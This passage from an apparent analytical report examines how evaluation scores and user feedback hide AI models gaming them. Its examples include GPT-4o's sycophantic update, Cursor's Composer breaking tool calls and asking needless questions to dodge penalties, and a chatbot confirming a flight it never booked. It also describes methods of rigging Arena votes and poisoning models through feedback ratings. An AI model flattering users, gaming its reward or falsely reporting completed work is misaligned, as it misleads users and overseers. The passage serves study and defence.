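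Users' ratings can also respond to real improvements. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the newer GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o. This difference was bigger than the effect of the extra sycophancy. The ordinary chatbot also improved people's accuracy on tasks with a right answer, even though it favoured their initial inclination.

The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code they were judging and still accepted almost half of the wrong programs, so being able to check isn't always enough. But they had only ten minutes and never had to use what they approved. Someone who relies on a program keeps running it on real data and is more likely to find the fault eventually.

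Users may still discover a problem too late to affect training, because coding products such as Composer and Copilot collect most reactions within minutes or hours of an edit. Being able to check whether the model did what they asked protects the training data only if users check before the developer records their reaction. Any traveller can find out whether a flight booking exists, but in Williams and colleagues' experiment the good rating came before that check.

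## How averages hide gaming

The change in an average score is the average of the changes in each group of users, weighted by the group's share of the total. Suppose an update raises approval by one percentage point among 98% of a chatbot's users and lowers it by 40 points among the other 2%. Average approval changes by 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 40 = +0.18 points, so the update looks like a slight improvement.

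*MixDPO* (2026) describes a similar problem in a small Llama model trained on people's choices between responses. It groups those people by education and measures how strongly the model favoured the responses each group preferred. The model tended to do worse than average for groups with little data, and an average that counts every comparison equally gives those groups little weight. Counting every group equally partly corrects this but makes the result depend more on chance, because a group of 50 people then affects it as much as a group of 5,000.

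Averages can also hide opposite changes that cancel out. Han and colleagues report that the version of Meta's chatbot trained moderately on predicted Love reactions broke safety rules on 12.8% of test prompts, up from 11.4% for the baseline, but wrongly refused 13.8% of harmless requests, down from 14.9%. An average of these two error rates would barely have changed.

The average score on a sycophancy benchmark can also hide harmful behavior. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) measures how models' accuracy changes under three kinds of pressure from a user, who is right in one case and wrong in the other two. The net score averages all three cases, while the harmful score covers only the two where the user is wrong. For a small Qwen model, fine-tuning gave a better net score than prompting (3.21 against 4.51, where lower is better) but a much worse harmful score (7.61 against 4.41).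 A developer who saw only the net score would have chosen the fine-tuned model, which lost more accuracy when the user was wrong.

Looking at groups and error types separately solves both problems, but it doesn't expose an exploit that users approve of, because the exploit also raises approval within the affected group. Williams and colleagues' model learned to flatter the 2% of users who rewarded it. In a chart of approval by group, the people it harmed would have appeared the most satisfied with the change.

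### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates ChatGPT by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in one model. It trains the model on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory.

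Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still scores higher by 0.6 points with one change and by 0.2 with two, but with all three, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem. OpenAI gave no estimate of how much each of its real changes contributed.

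The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations. It also did well in a small A/B test, in which OpenAI looked at thumbs up and down, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the evaluation and test results rather than hold it back because of the testers' impressions alone.

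The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, April 28, which took about a day.

Both kinds of score had failed to reveal the sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked it, although the company's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it. Splitting the offline results more finely would not have helped, because no task measured the problem. The A/B test exposed real users to the new behaviour, but it recorded whether they liked the model, and they did. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, attributes the problem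 to too much focus on short-term feedback. It adds that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

### What OpenAI was counting

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives more detail about the A/B test. Engineers had made many versions of the update and chose the few with the best intelligence and safety scores to test on users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of the standout version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

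The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI describes a less specific warning, writing that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed people millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. Engineers kept training on them because the model was popular, although some staff warned that relying on them too much could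 make the model unsafe. When a model becomes more popular without becoming more capable, there is good reason to check whether it is exploiting its users, though it may simply be more pleasant.

OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. After it released GPT-5 in August, it analysed a sample and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. If all of them had switched from approving to disapproving, average approval would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points. The analysis doesn't show how many people HH affected, or whether ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms.

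Users exposed HH within days, which partly supports the Cursor developers' claim that exploits become bug reports. But the complaints came from the most vocal users, after the test group's ratings and return visits had favoured the release, and they led to only a partial fix. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored was among those its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

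Other users wanted the agreeable model. When OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Some of them protested that its successor was cold. More about OpenAI's internal measures may yet become public. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company in June for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention.

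### Risky conversations that users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest for three risks: that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, take over their moral judgements, or make their personal decisions for them. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote messages to romantic partners that users apparently sent word for word.

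Severe cases were rare, at an estimated 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for decisions, according to Anthropic. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would still mean about 76,000 severe cases. The risks were also concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations.

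To study users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumb up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than conversations overall. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or judgement, often by saying they regretted it. But ratings were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, and someone who doesn't know that a belief is false has no reason to report a problem.

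These results don't prove that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious Claude. The AI rater was also imprecise. It came within one severity level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but a mild case rated as moderate counts as agreement by that standard.

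Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model would correct for users' apparent preference for disempowering responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such responses, generated 32 responses to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selection did not change the rate of disempowering responses much, so the reward model neither favoured them nor gave much protection against them.

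### How many conversations to read

A developer who can't rely on ratings has to examine the conversations themselves. If a proportion p of conversations is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of containing a harmful one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A 95% chance requires a sample of 2,995, and for any rare problem with frequency p, the number needed is close to 3/p. A reviewer who overlooks half of the harmful conversations would have to read about 6,000 to be 95% sure of spotting one.

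Sampling only from a suspected group can greatly reduce the number of conversations a developer must read to find harmful ones. If relationship conversations are 5% of the total, for example, and the developer reads only those, the number needed depends on how many of the harmful conversations are in that group.

| Share of all harmful conversations that are in the group | Harmful rate within the group | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
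|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 149 |
| Half | 1% | 299 |
| 5%, the same as the group's share of traffic | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

Correctly guessing which groups have a problem can shrink the sample needed by a factor of up to 20, but a wrong guess can make a serious problem look absent. A sensible compromise is to take most of the sample from suspected groups and the rest at random. In Sharma and colleagues' data, about 8% of relationship conversations carried a moderate or severe risk, so 36 conversations from that group would be enough to check for these milder problems.

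Finding one harmful conversation proves that the problem exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of harmful conversations from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a developer needs about 23,500 random conversations from each version. Few teams could read that many, so developers use AI classifiers, which produce false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, and a classifier catches all of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it will flag 1,000 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. About one in 11 flagged conversations will then be harmful, compared with one in 1,000 in a random sample.

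### Splitting the results

Han and colleagues used an AI classifier to sort the prompts in Meta's live test by purpose and found that, among the ten most common uses, the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The overall gain of 28% is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot got better at, for example, answering factual questions. Relationship conversations also carried the most risk in Anthropic's study. The two chatbots are different, and extra hearts aren't evidence of harm, but a team with limited time could reasonably read the relationship conversations first.

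Each split needs more data. With a million prompts per version, the margin of error on the change in Love reactions was about 9 percentage points either way. If Meta's ten uses were equally common, each would have 100,000 prompts per version and a margin of about 28 points, so a 9.7% gain would be undetectable within any one use. More splits also mean more false alarms. If nothing has changed, ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of showing at least one "significant" difference.

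Developers can split results only by characteristics they have data on, and no product has a record of which users are gullible. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a model tuned to average preferences may serve some subgroups poorly, so developers need to measure effects within subgroups. But often at most one user scores a response, so the developer has to estimate how a different kind of user would have reacted to it.

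Even a well-chosen split can leave the cause of a change unclear. In the conversations that Claude users rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. High-risk topics also became more common, but the rate of disempowerment potential rose within those topics too, so the change in topics can't be the whole explanation. People may also have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations as Claude made fewer basic mistakes. Risky conversations would then make up a larger share of the rated ones even if they were no more common in general use.

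### Counting behaviour and waiting for outcomes

Developers can also count the model's behaviours directly, without relying on user reactions. In Meta's test, about 620 responses from each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting that the most heavily trained version said goodbye more often. Counting behaviours takes far less data than counting heart reactions because developers can check every response, including the vast majority that get no reaction.

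It is hard to know what to count. Han and colleagues tracked response length because models often learn to exploit it, but their models exploited farewells instead. They note that rewards based on users' reactions are especially hard to interpret because users, not researchers, decide what to reward. A count of farewells also needs interpretation, since "bye" is a good response to a user who is leaving.

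Another remedy is to measure outcomes later, when users have had time to discover how good an answer was. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Claude users who regretted their actions gave low ratings, which suggests that measuring later could catch some harms. It would miss false beliefs that people never recognize as false. It also takes time, and other things change in the meantime.

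Some long-term measures, such as the daily return visits on which HH did well, can also reward the wrong thing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, but a company that treats frequent use as a sign of satisfaction will still count some of its worst-off users among its most satisfied.

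### Benchmark totals

A benchmark total has the same weakness, because a task the model solved and a task it exploited both count as one pass. Suppose one version of a coding agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and passes 2 more by finding the answers online. The next version solves 54 and looks up the answers to 12. The score rises from 62% to 66%, although the agent now solves fewer tasks.

Benchmark runs are easier to audit than live conversations. Reviewers can ignore the failures because every exploit that affects the score is among the passes. In this example, 18% of the new version's passes are exploits, so reading about 15 passes at random would give a 95% chance of finding one. An AI auditor can also read every attempt, as Cursor's did for SWE-Bench Pro.

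The developer can then report solved, exploited and failed tasks separately, but can't tell from an exploited task whether the model could have solved it without the exploit. If every retrieved fix had counted as a failure, Claude Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% in Cursor's audit, but it scored 73% when it could no longer look up the fixes.

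## Deliberate manipulation of votes and feedback

People also manipulate scores deliberately, and live feedback gives them more opportunities than a fixed test because anyone can contribute to the score. The best-studied target is Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' choices between pairs of responses. A high rank is good publicity, so developers and their rivals have reasons to influence it, as do gamblers.

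### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better response or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a favourite company. Visitors also write their own prompts, so there is no fixed set of answers for a model to memorise. More than a million people had visited the site by the time its founders described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

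Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the formula for the probability that model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

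This is the formula used to train reward models on annotators' comparisons, with a different scale. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Arena finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable, so it can compare two models even if they have never been paired in a vote.

Small differences in rating can move a model several places in the rankings. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed the top two models in mid-November at 1527 and 1520 points. With that gap, the leader would be expected to win only 51% of battles between them. Places seven to ten were within two points of each other, and 11 more points would have lifted the tenth-placed model to fourth. Arena's margins of error are wide enough that many of these places are effectively ties, but developers can still announce their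 rank in a press release.

### The dispute over private testing

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under invented names and see the results before deciding what to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the months before it released Llama 4, and that Google had ten. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

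A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score gets an inflated score, an effect known as the winner's curse. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 100 points from choosing the best of 10 variants, but elsewhere in the paper they report about 50 points for 20 variants. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, because the best of 20 is on average better than the best of 10.

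They also tested this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Given the margins of error, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. A developer could therefore gain several places by entering one model twice and keeping the better result.

Arena replied that the simulation was unrelated to its site. Singh and colleagues had drawn scores from a bell curve around 1200, and the size of the gain depended entirely on the width they chose for the curve. In Arena's own simulation, the effect was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank to zero as new votes arrived.

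A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for voting noise. If a model wins half its battles, its win rate after 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of 0.5/√3,000, or about 0.9 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high.

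The noise on the real site may be slightly larger. In September 2026, the leading model had a margin of error of ±5 points on 27,189 votes, according to an earlier edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Scaled to 3,000 votes, that margin implies a gain of about 17 points. These gains also shrink as new votes come in. If Arena keeps the 3,000 votes from private testing and adds 24,000 new ones, a 14-point advantage falls to less than 2 points.

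Noise alone can't produce a gain of 100 points from ten variants. Such a gain would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, so most of the differences between them would have to be real. The two sides disagree mainly about how to treat these real differences. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes them up with random error, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

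Suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 25 points, and voting noise has a standard deviation of 6. The highest measured score will be about 58 points above the average, and about 55 of those points will reflect real differences. Those 55 points will remain as new votes come in, because new visitors will also prefer that variant. Private testing therefore gives a large, lasting advantage if the variants differ, but only a small, temporary one if they are nearly identical.

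Singh and colleagues have some evidence that variants can differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. But one pair of models can't show how much variants usually differ, and nobody outside Meta knows how different Meta's 27 variants were.

Even a real advantage on Arena shows only that Arena's voters prefer a model. A developer that tests several variants can choose the one those voters like best, so a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one whose developer tested fewer. Arena replied that any developer could test privately, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 alone. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories between January and March 2025.

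Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the prompts on the site. They also trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. Increasing that data from 0% to 70% of the training mixture raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a static benchmark built to resemble Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with real voters. ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena ratings, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena prompts.

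Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the model's release. This deals with the noise in the scores, but Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' proposals to publish every private score and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several variants and receive the results privately.

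### Llama 4 Maverick

The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that scored well on Arena in April 2025 differed from the version that people could download. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to tighten its rules.

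The rating misled people because it was for a different model from the one Meta was releasing. This required no dishonest votes. Visitors presumably did prefer the customised model's answers, and more votes would only have made its rating more precise. Arena now requires developers who want a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the right one.

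### How length and formatting win votes

A developer can try to win Arena votes by improving how a model's answers are presented. A long answer with headings and bullet points looks thorough, and voters get no reward for the effort of checking whether it is correct. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model trained on a reward derived from Arena votes became better at persuading people that its wrong answers were right.

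LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced a correction for style. It measures how the two responses in each battle differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. It then adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

advantage of A over B = (R_A − R_B) + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in headings) + …

The calculation estimates the style effects, b₁, b₂ and so on, at the same time as the ratings. Suppose one model beats another 57% of the time, a lead of 49 points, and its answers are much longer. If the extra length is estimated from votes across all models to add 30 points, the adjusted lead is 19 points. The model's expected win rate would then be about 53% if the answers were equally long and similarly formatted.

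The text leaderboard now applies this adjustment by default, according to the betting market rules in Accrue's *which company has top ai model end of december style control on*. The adjustment reduces the votes a model can gain by padding its answers, but it doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If better models tend to write longer answers because the questions need them, the adjustment may remove some credit they deserve. It also doesn't correct for traits that nobody has measured, such as cheerfulness or flattery, so a developer can still gain votes through them.

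In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting for style in its ranking of models that search the web, because it had found that style affected votes differently there. It has since used the same technique to correct for two other biases in a new type of battle that starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the response on the left, and models had an advantage if their developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the calculation in May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

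Surge AI argues that these votes reward "superficiality over accuracy" and that developers should not optimise for them. Surge AI sells human-labelled data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that free public votes are a poor substitute, but its complaint is plausible. Willison, who does not sell evaluations, was also suspicious of the ranking because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Willison's everyday choice, was only 20th. One person's preference is weak evidence, but someone who works with a model all day learns things about it that a visitor can't learn from judging one response.

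### Rigging the vote

Private testing and attractive formatting both rely on sincere votes, but people could also cast insincere ones. They need not work for a developer, since anyone who bets on the rankings could have a motive. The betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket will settle bets on the best AI model by checking Arena's text ranking on December 31, 2026, according to DeFi Rate. Both use the ranking without the style adjustment. Struct's *will xai have the best ai model on october 31*, a page of market data, lists $1.88 million in trades on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June.

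Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many votes someone would need to rig Arena's rankings. Both used simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes and did not manipulate the live site. Both research teams had warned Arena months earlier.

To rig an anonymous vote, an attacker must first work out which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written a response. In their simulation, moving a leading model by one place often took fewer than 1,000 votes, and moving a model from fifth to first took 3,127. Models near the bottom had fewer genuine votes and were easier to move.

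Any one model appears in only a small fraction of battles, so the rigger would have to start about 206,000 of them to cast the 3,127 votes. Min and colleagues found that a rigger could avoid most of this work by also voting in battles that don't include the target model. Arena calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between two other models slightly affects the target's position. A rigger who used every battle could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that Arena needed stronger ones.

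The Google and university researchers estimated that rigging an undefended leaderboard would cost about $440, almost all of it for building the tool that identifies the model. They then considered ways to raise that cost. Requiring logins and limiting how much each account can do would force a rigger to obtain many accounts. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for software, would add a cost to every vote.

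Refusing to count repeated prompts could be even more effective, because the rigger would have to spend about $2.20 preparing the identifying tool for each new prompt. At that price, 206,000 battles would cost about $450,000. This defence would work less well against developers rigging votes for their own models, because they can recognise their models' responses in other ways.

Arena can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. In the simulations, this worked against careless riggers but not against those who imitated ordinary voters. Publishing slightly inaccurate ratings and seeing who copied the errors could catch some of the imitators, but it makes the leaderboard less useful to everyone else. No defence would stop someone who could pay large numbers of real people to vote.

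Arena already had protection against bots, and at the time it knew of no attempt to rig the ranking. It has since added several filters. In July 2025, it limited how many votes it counts for the most repeated prompts, which removed around 10% of all votes. It also strengthened its filter against prompts meant to reveal a model's identity, which account for less than 4%. In September, it began discarding votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

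When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings hardly changed. The votes these filters can detect were therefore probably not distorting the rankings much by then. This result provides no evidence about manipulators whose voting patterns look normal.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena no longer ranks models by votes alone. Its *Product Changelog* records a ranking for factual accuracy, added in July 2026, and another that replaces voters with reward models trained on their past preferences. The second saves time but may reproduce the voters' weaknesses, since a reward model that has learned that people prefer long answers will also score them higher.

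In June, Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks agents in live sessions. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents act without permission, wrongly attribute decisions to the user, or claim to have completed work they haven't.

The first version of the index relied on users' objections to find these failures. In November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena began using AI models from several developers to read whole sessions instead, and it now records a failure when a majority of them agree. It made the change partly to catch failures that users don't notice, such as an agent scheduling a newsletter when the user had asked only whether it was scheduled. Measured failure rates generally rose, but part of the rise may come from stricter definitions that Arena introduced at the same time, so it doesn't show exactly how much users had missed.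 The models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

Arena also has a growing financial interest in the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. This doesn't show that Arena favours its customers, and Arena would lose its main asset if people stopped trusting the ranking. But a developer who pays for detailed analysis of voters' preferences can learn more about how to win votes than one who sees only the public scores.

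### Poisoning a model through its feedback buttons

A rigged vote on Arena changes a ranking, while a dishonest thumbs up in a product can change the model itself if the developer trains on it. Williams and colleagues had warned that some users might give feedback strategically. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such users could teach a model something false or harmful.

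The attacker in this study can send prompts and rate the responses, like any other user, but can't write the responses or access the training system. The researchers mixed a few hundred malicious ratings with a larger number of ordinary ones and trained small open models on the mix. Afterwards, when offered a choice of statements, the models were much more likely to choose the attacker's false claim about an invented animal or a piece of financial news. They also wrote insecure code more often.

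In these experiments, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total, unlike on Arena, where honest users gradually outweigh a few dishonest ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because honest ratings are mostly about other subjects. A thousand people who approve of a recipe, for example, do nothing to correct a false claim about a company. If they're right, a popular product isn't necessarily safer than a small one, and obscure subjects are at the greatest risk because few honest users ask about them.

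A static benchmark would probably miss the attack as well. The researchers ran a general knowledge test before and after training, and the scores barely changed.

The effect was much weaker when models answered in their own words. Insecure code still appeared often, but false claims rarely did unless malicious ratings made up a very large share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suspect it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new claim.

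The study used models with about 7 billion parameters, trained without any of the filters that a commercial developer might apply. It therefore shows that feedback can carry false information into a model, but not that anyone could do this to a major chatbot. A developer could reduce the risk by limiting how much any one account contributes, much as the Copilot team caps the characters it counts per person, and by checking for sudden clusters of ratings on the same subject.

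### What each kind of attack costs

Most of the effort in gaming a benchmark goes into finding a flaw in its tasks or harness. After that, gaining more points takes almost no effort, and BenchJack's exploits needed no accounts or votes. The benefit can disappear quickly, though, because repairing the harness stops everyone from using the flaw and developers can rerun the test.

Manipulating a live signal takes accounts and votes, and a larger effect takes more of both. The operator can make manipulation harder with logins, limits and filters, though each of these also inconveniences honest users or discards some of their votes. On Arena, a steady supply of genuine votes dilutes the false ones, and Arena can delete any false votes it identifies and recalculate the ratings. Poisoned feedback is harder to undo, because deleting it doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

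Arena's rules allow developers to test many model variants privately and release the one that visitors like best. This is an easier way to improve their rank than hacking or using fake accounts.

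## What happens after an exploit is found

When developers discover that a model has gamed a score, they have to find out how and close the gap. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that live use helps with this. They accept that training on live use makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because the model can exploit any step in the system that collects users' reactions and turns them into a reward. But they argue that it is also harder for the model to get away with. A model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score, and nothing outside the test contradicts it. Real users who are trying to get something done will object, and their objections in effect serve as bug reports for the developers.

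Jackson and colleagues give two examples from Composer. (Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, but its developers published their accounts of Composer's training under the old name.)

### Broken tool calls

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it.

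Suppose success earns a reward of +1 and failure −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. The average reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the model breaks the call, the example is discarded and counts as 0 because it has no effect on the weights, so breaking the call is better than trying. For a chance of success p, the average reward for trying is 2p − 1, so breaking the call is better on any task where p is below 50%.

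Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative. With the invented numbers, breaking a call then scores −1, so the model does better by trying whenever it has any chance of succeeding.

The exploit would also have improved the average a developer might watch. Suppose users set 700 easy tasks, of which the model completes 90%, and 300 hard ones, of which it completes 30%.

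| What the model does | Tasks completed | Average reward over recorded examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every task | 720 | 0.44 |
| Breaks its calls on hard tasks, and the developer discards them | 630 | 0.80 |
| Breaks its calls on hard tasks, and the developer counts them as failures | 630 | 0.26 |

When the developer discards the broken calls, the average reward nearly doubles although users get less work done. Users with unfinished tasks may well complain, but the developer discards their complaints with the rest of the example, so even unforgiving users offer no protection against this kind of exploit. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered this exploit. In the invented case, a count of discarded examples would have revealed it, since the number rises from almost none to 300 in 1,000.

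### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. If it asks the user a question instead, it can't lose reward for bad code, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification.

Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a question is often the right response. But Composer also had an incentive to avoid editing. Cursor's Tab model has a similar incentive by design, and stays silent when the programmer probably wouldn't accept a suggestion. Tab's silence barely inconveniences the programmer, but someone who has asked Composer for a change still needs it. Because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, Composer's incentive never reversed, however rarely it edited. Its rate of edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

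Cursor has not published the new formula, but a simple version shows the difficulty. If a kept edit earns +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0, the model scores higher on average by asking whenever the chance that the user keeps the edit is below 50%. Scoring each question −0.4 instead lowers that threshold to 30%. It also discourages questions the model should ask, because the penalty is the same whether or not the request was ambiguous.

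Cursor caught this exploit through its own monitoring. An individual user would have seen one reasonable question, and only the falling rate of edits across many conversations showed that something was wrong. So neither of Cursor's examples is a clear case of users reporting an exploit.

### When a complaint works as a bug report

An exploit becomes a bug report only if someone notices it, minds it, and can trace it to its cause. A problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, met these conditions in 2026, although it came from a company decision and not a reward exploit. Anthropic had lowered the agent's default effort setting to medium because, in its internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much less delay on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium,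 and after more complaints it reversed the change on April 7. The cause was easy to trace because the complaints began soon after a single known change.

The same case shows why written complaints can be more informative than behaviour. A developer who looked only at whether people changed the setting might have concluded that most were content with it.

Other exploits fail one of the conditions. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, users couldn't see the error message, so they couldn't tell that the chatbot had confirmed a flight it hadn't booked. Users of Meta's chatbot could see how cheerful it had become and sent it more hearts. People who noticed GPT-4o's flattery complained, but OpenAI had combined several changes in the update and could offer only an early assessment of which ones were responsible. Of these three exploits and Cursor's two, users are known to have exposed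 only GPT-4o's flattery.

Cursor's argument also assumes that the reward is accurate. Jackson and colleagues write that raising the reward leads to a better model by definition "if our reward truly captures what users want". That is true, but an exploit exists only because the reward doesn't fully capture what users want.

A more modest version of the argument is plausible, in which each exploit reveals a fault in the reward and each repair brings it closer to what users want. This works if developers find exploits faster than new ones appear and their repairs don't create more exploits. It also works only for faults that make users unhappy. A reward that perfectly captured what users want when they give a rating would still favour flattery for users who want to be flattered.

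### Exploits in simulated training

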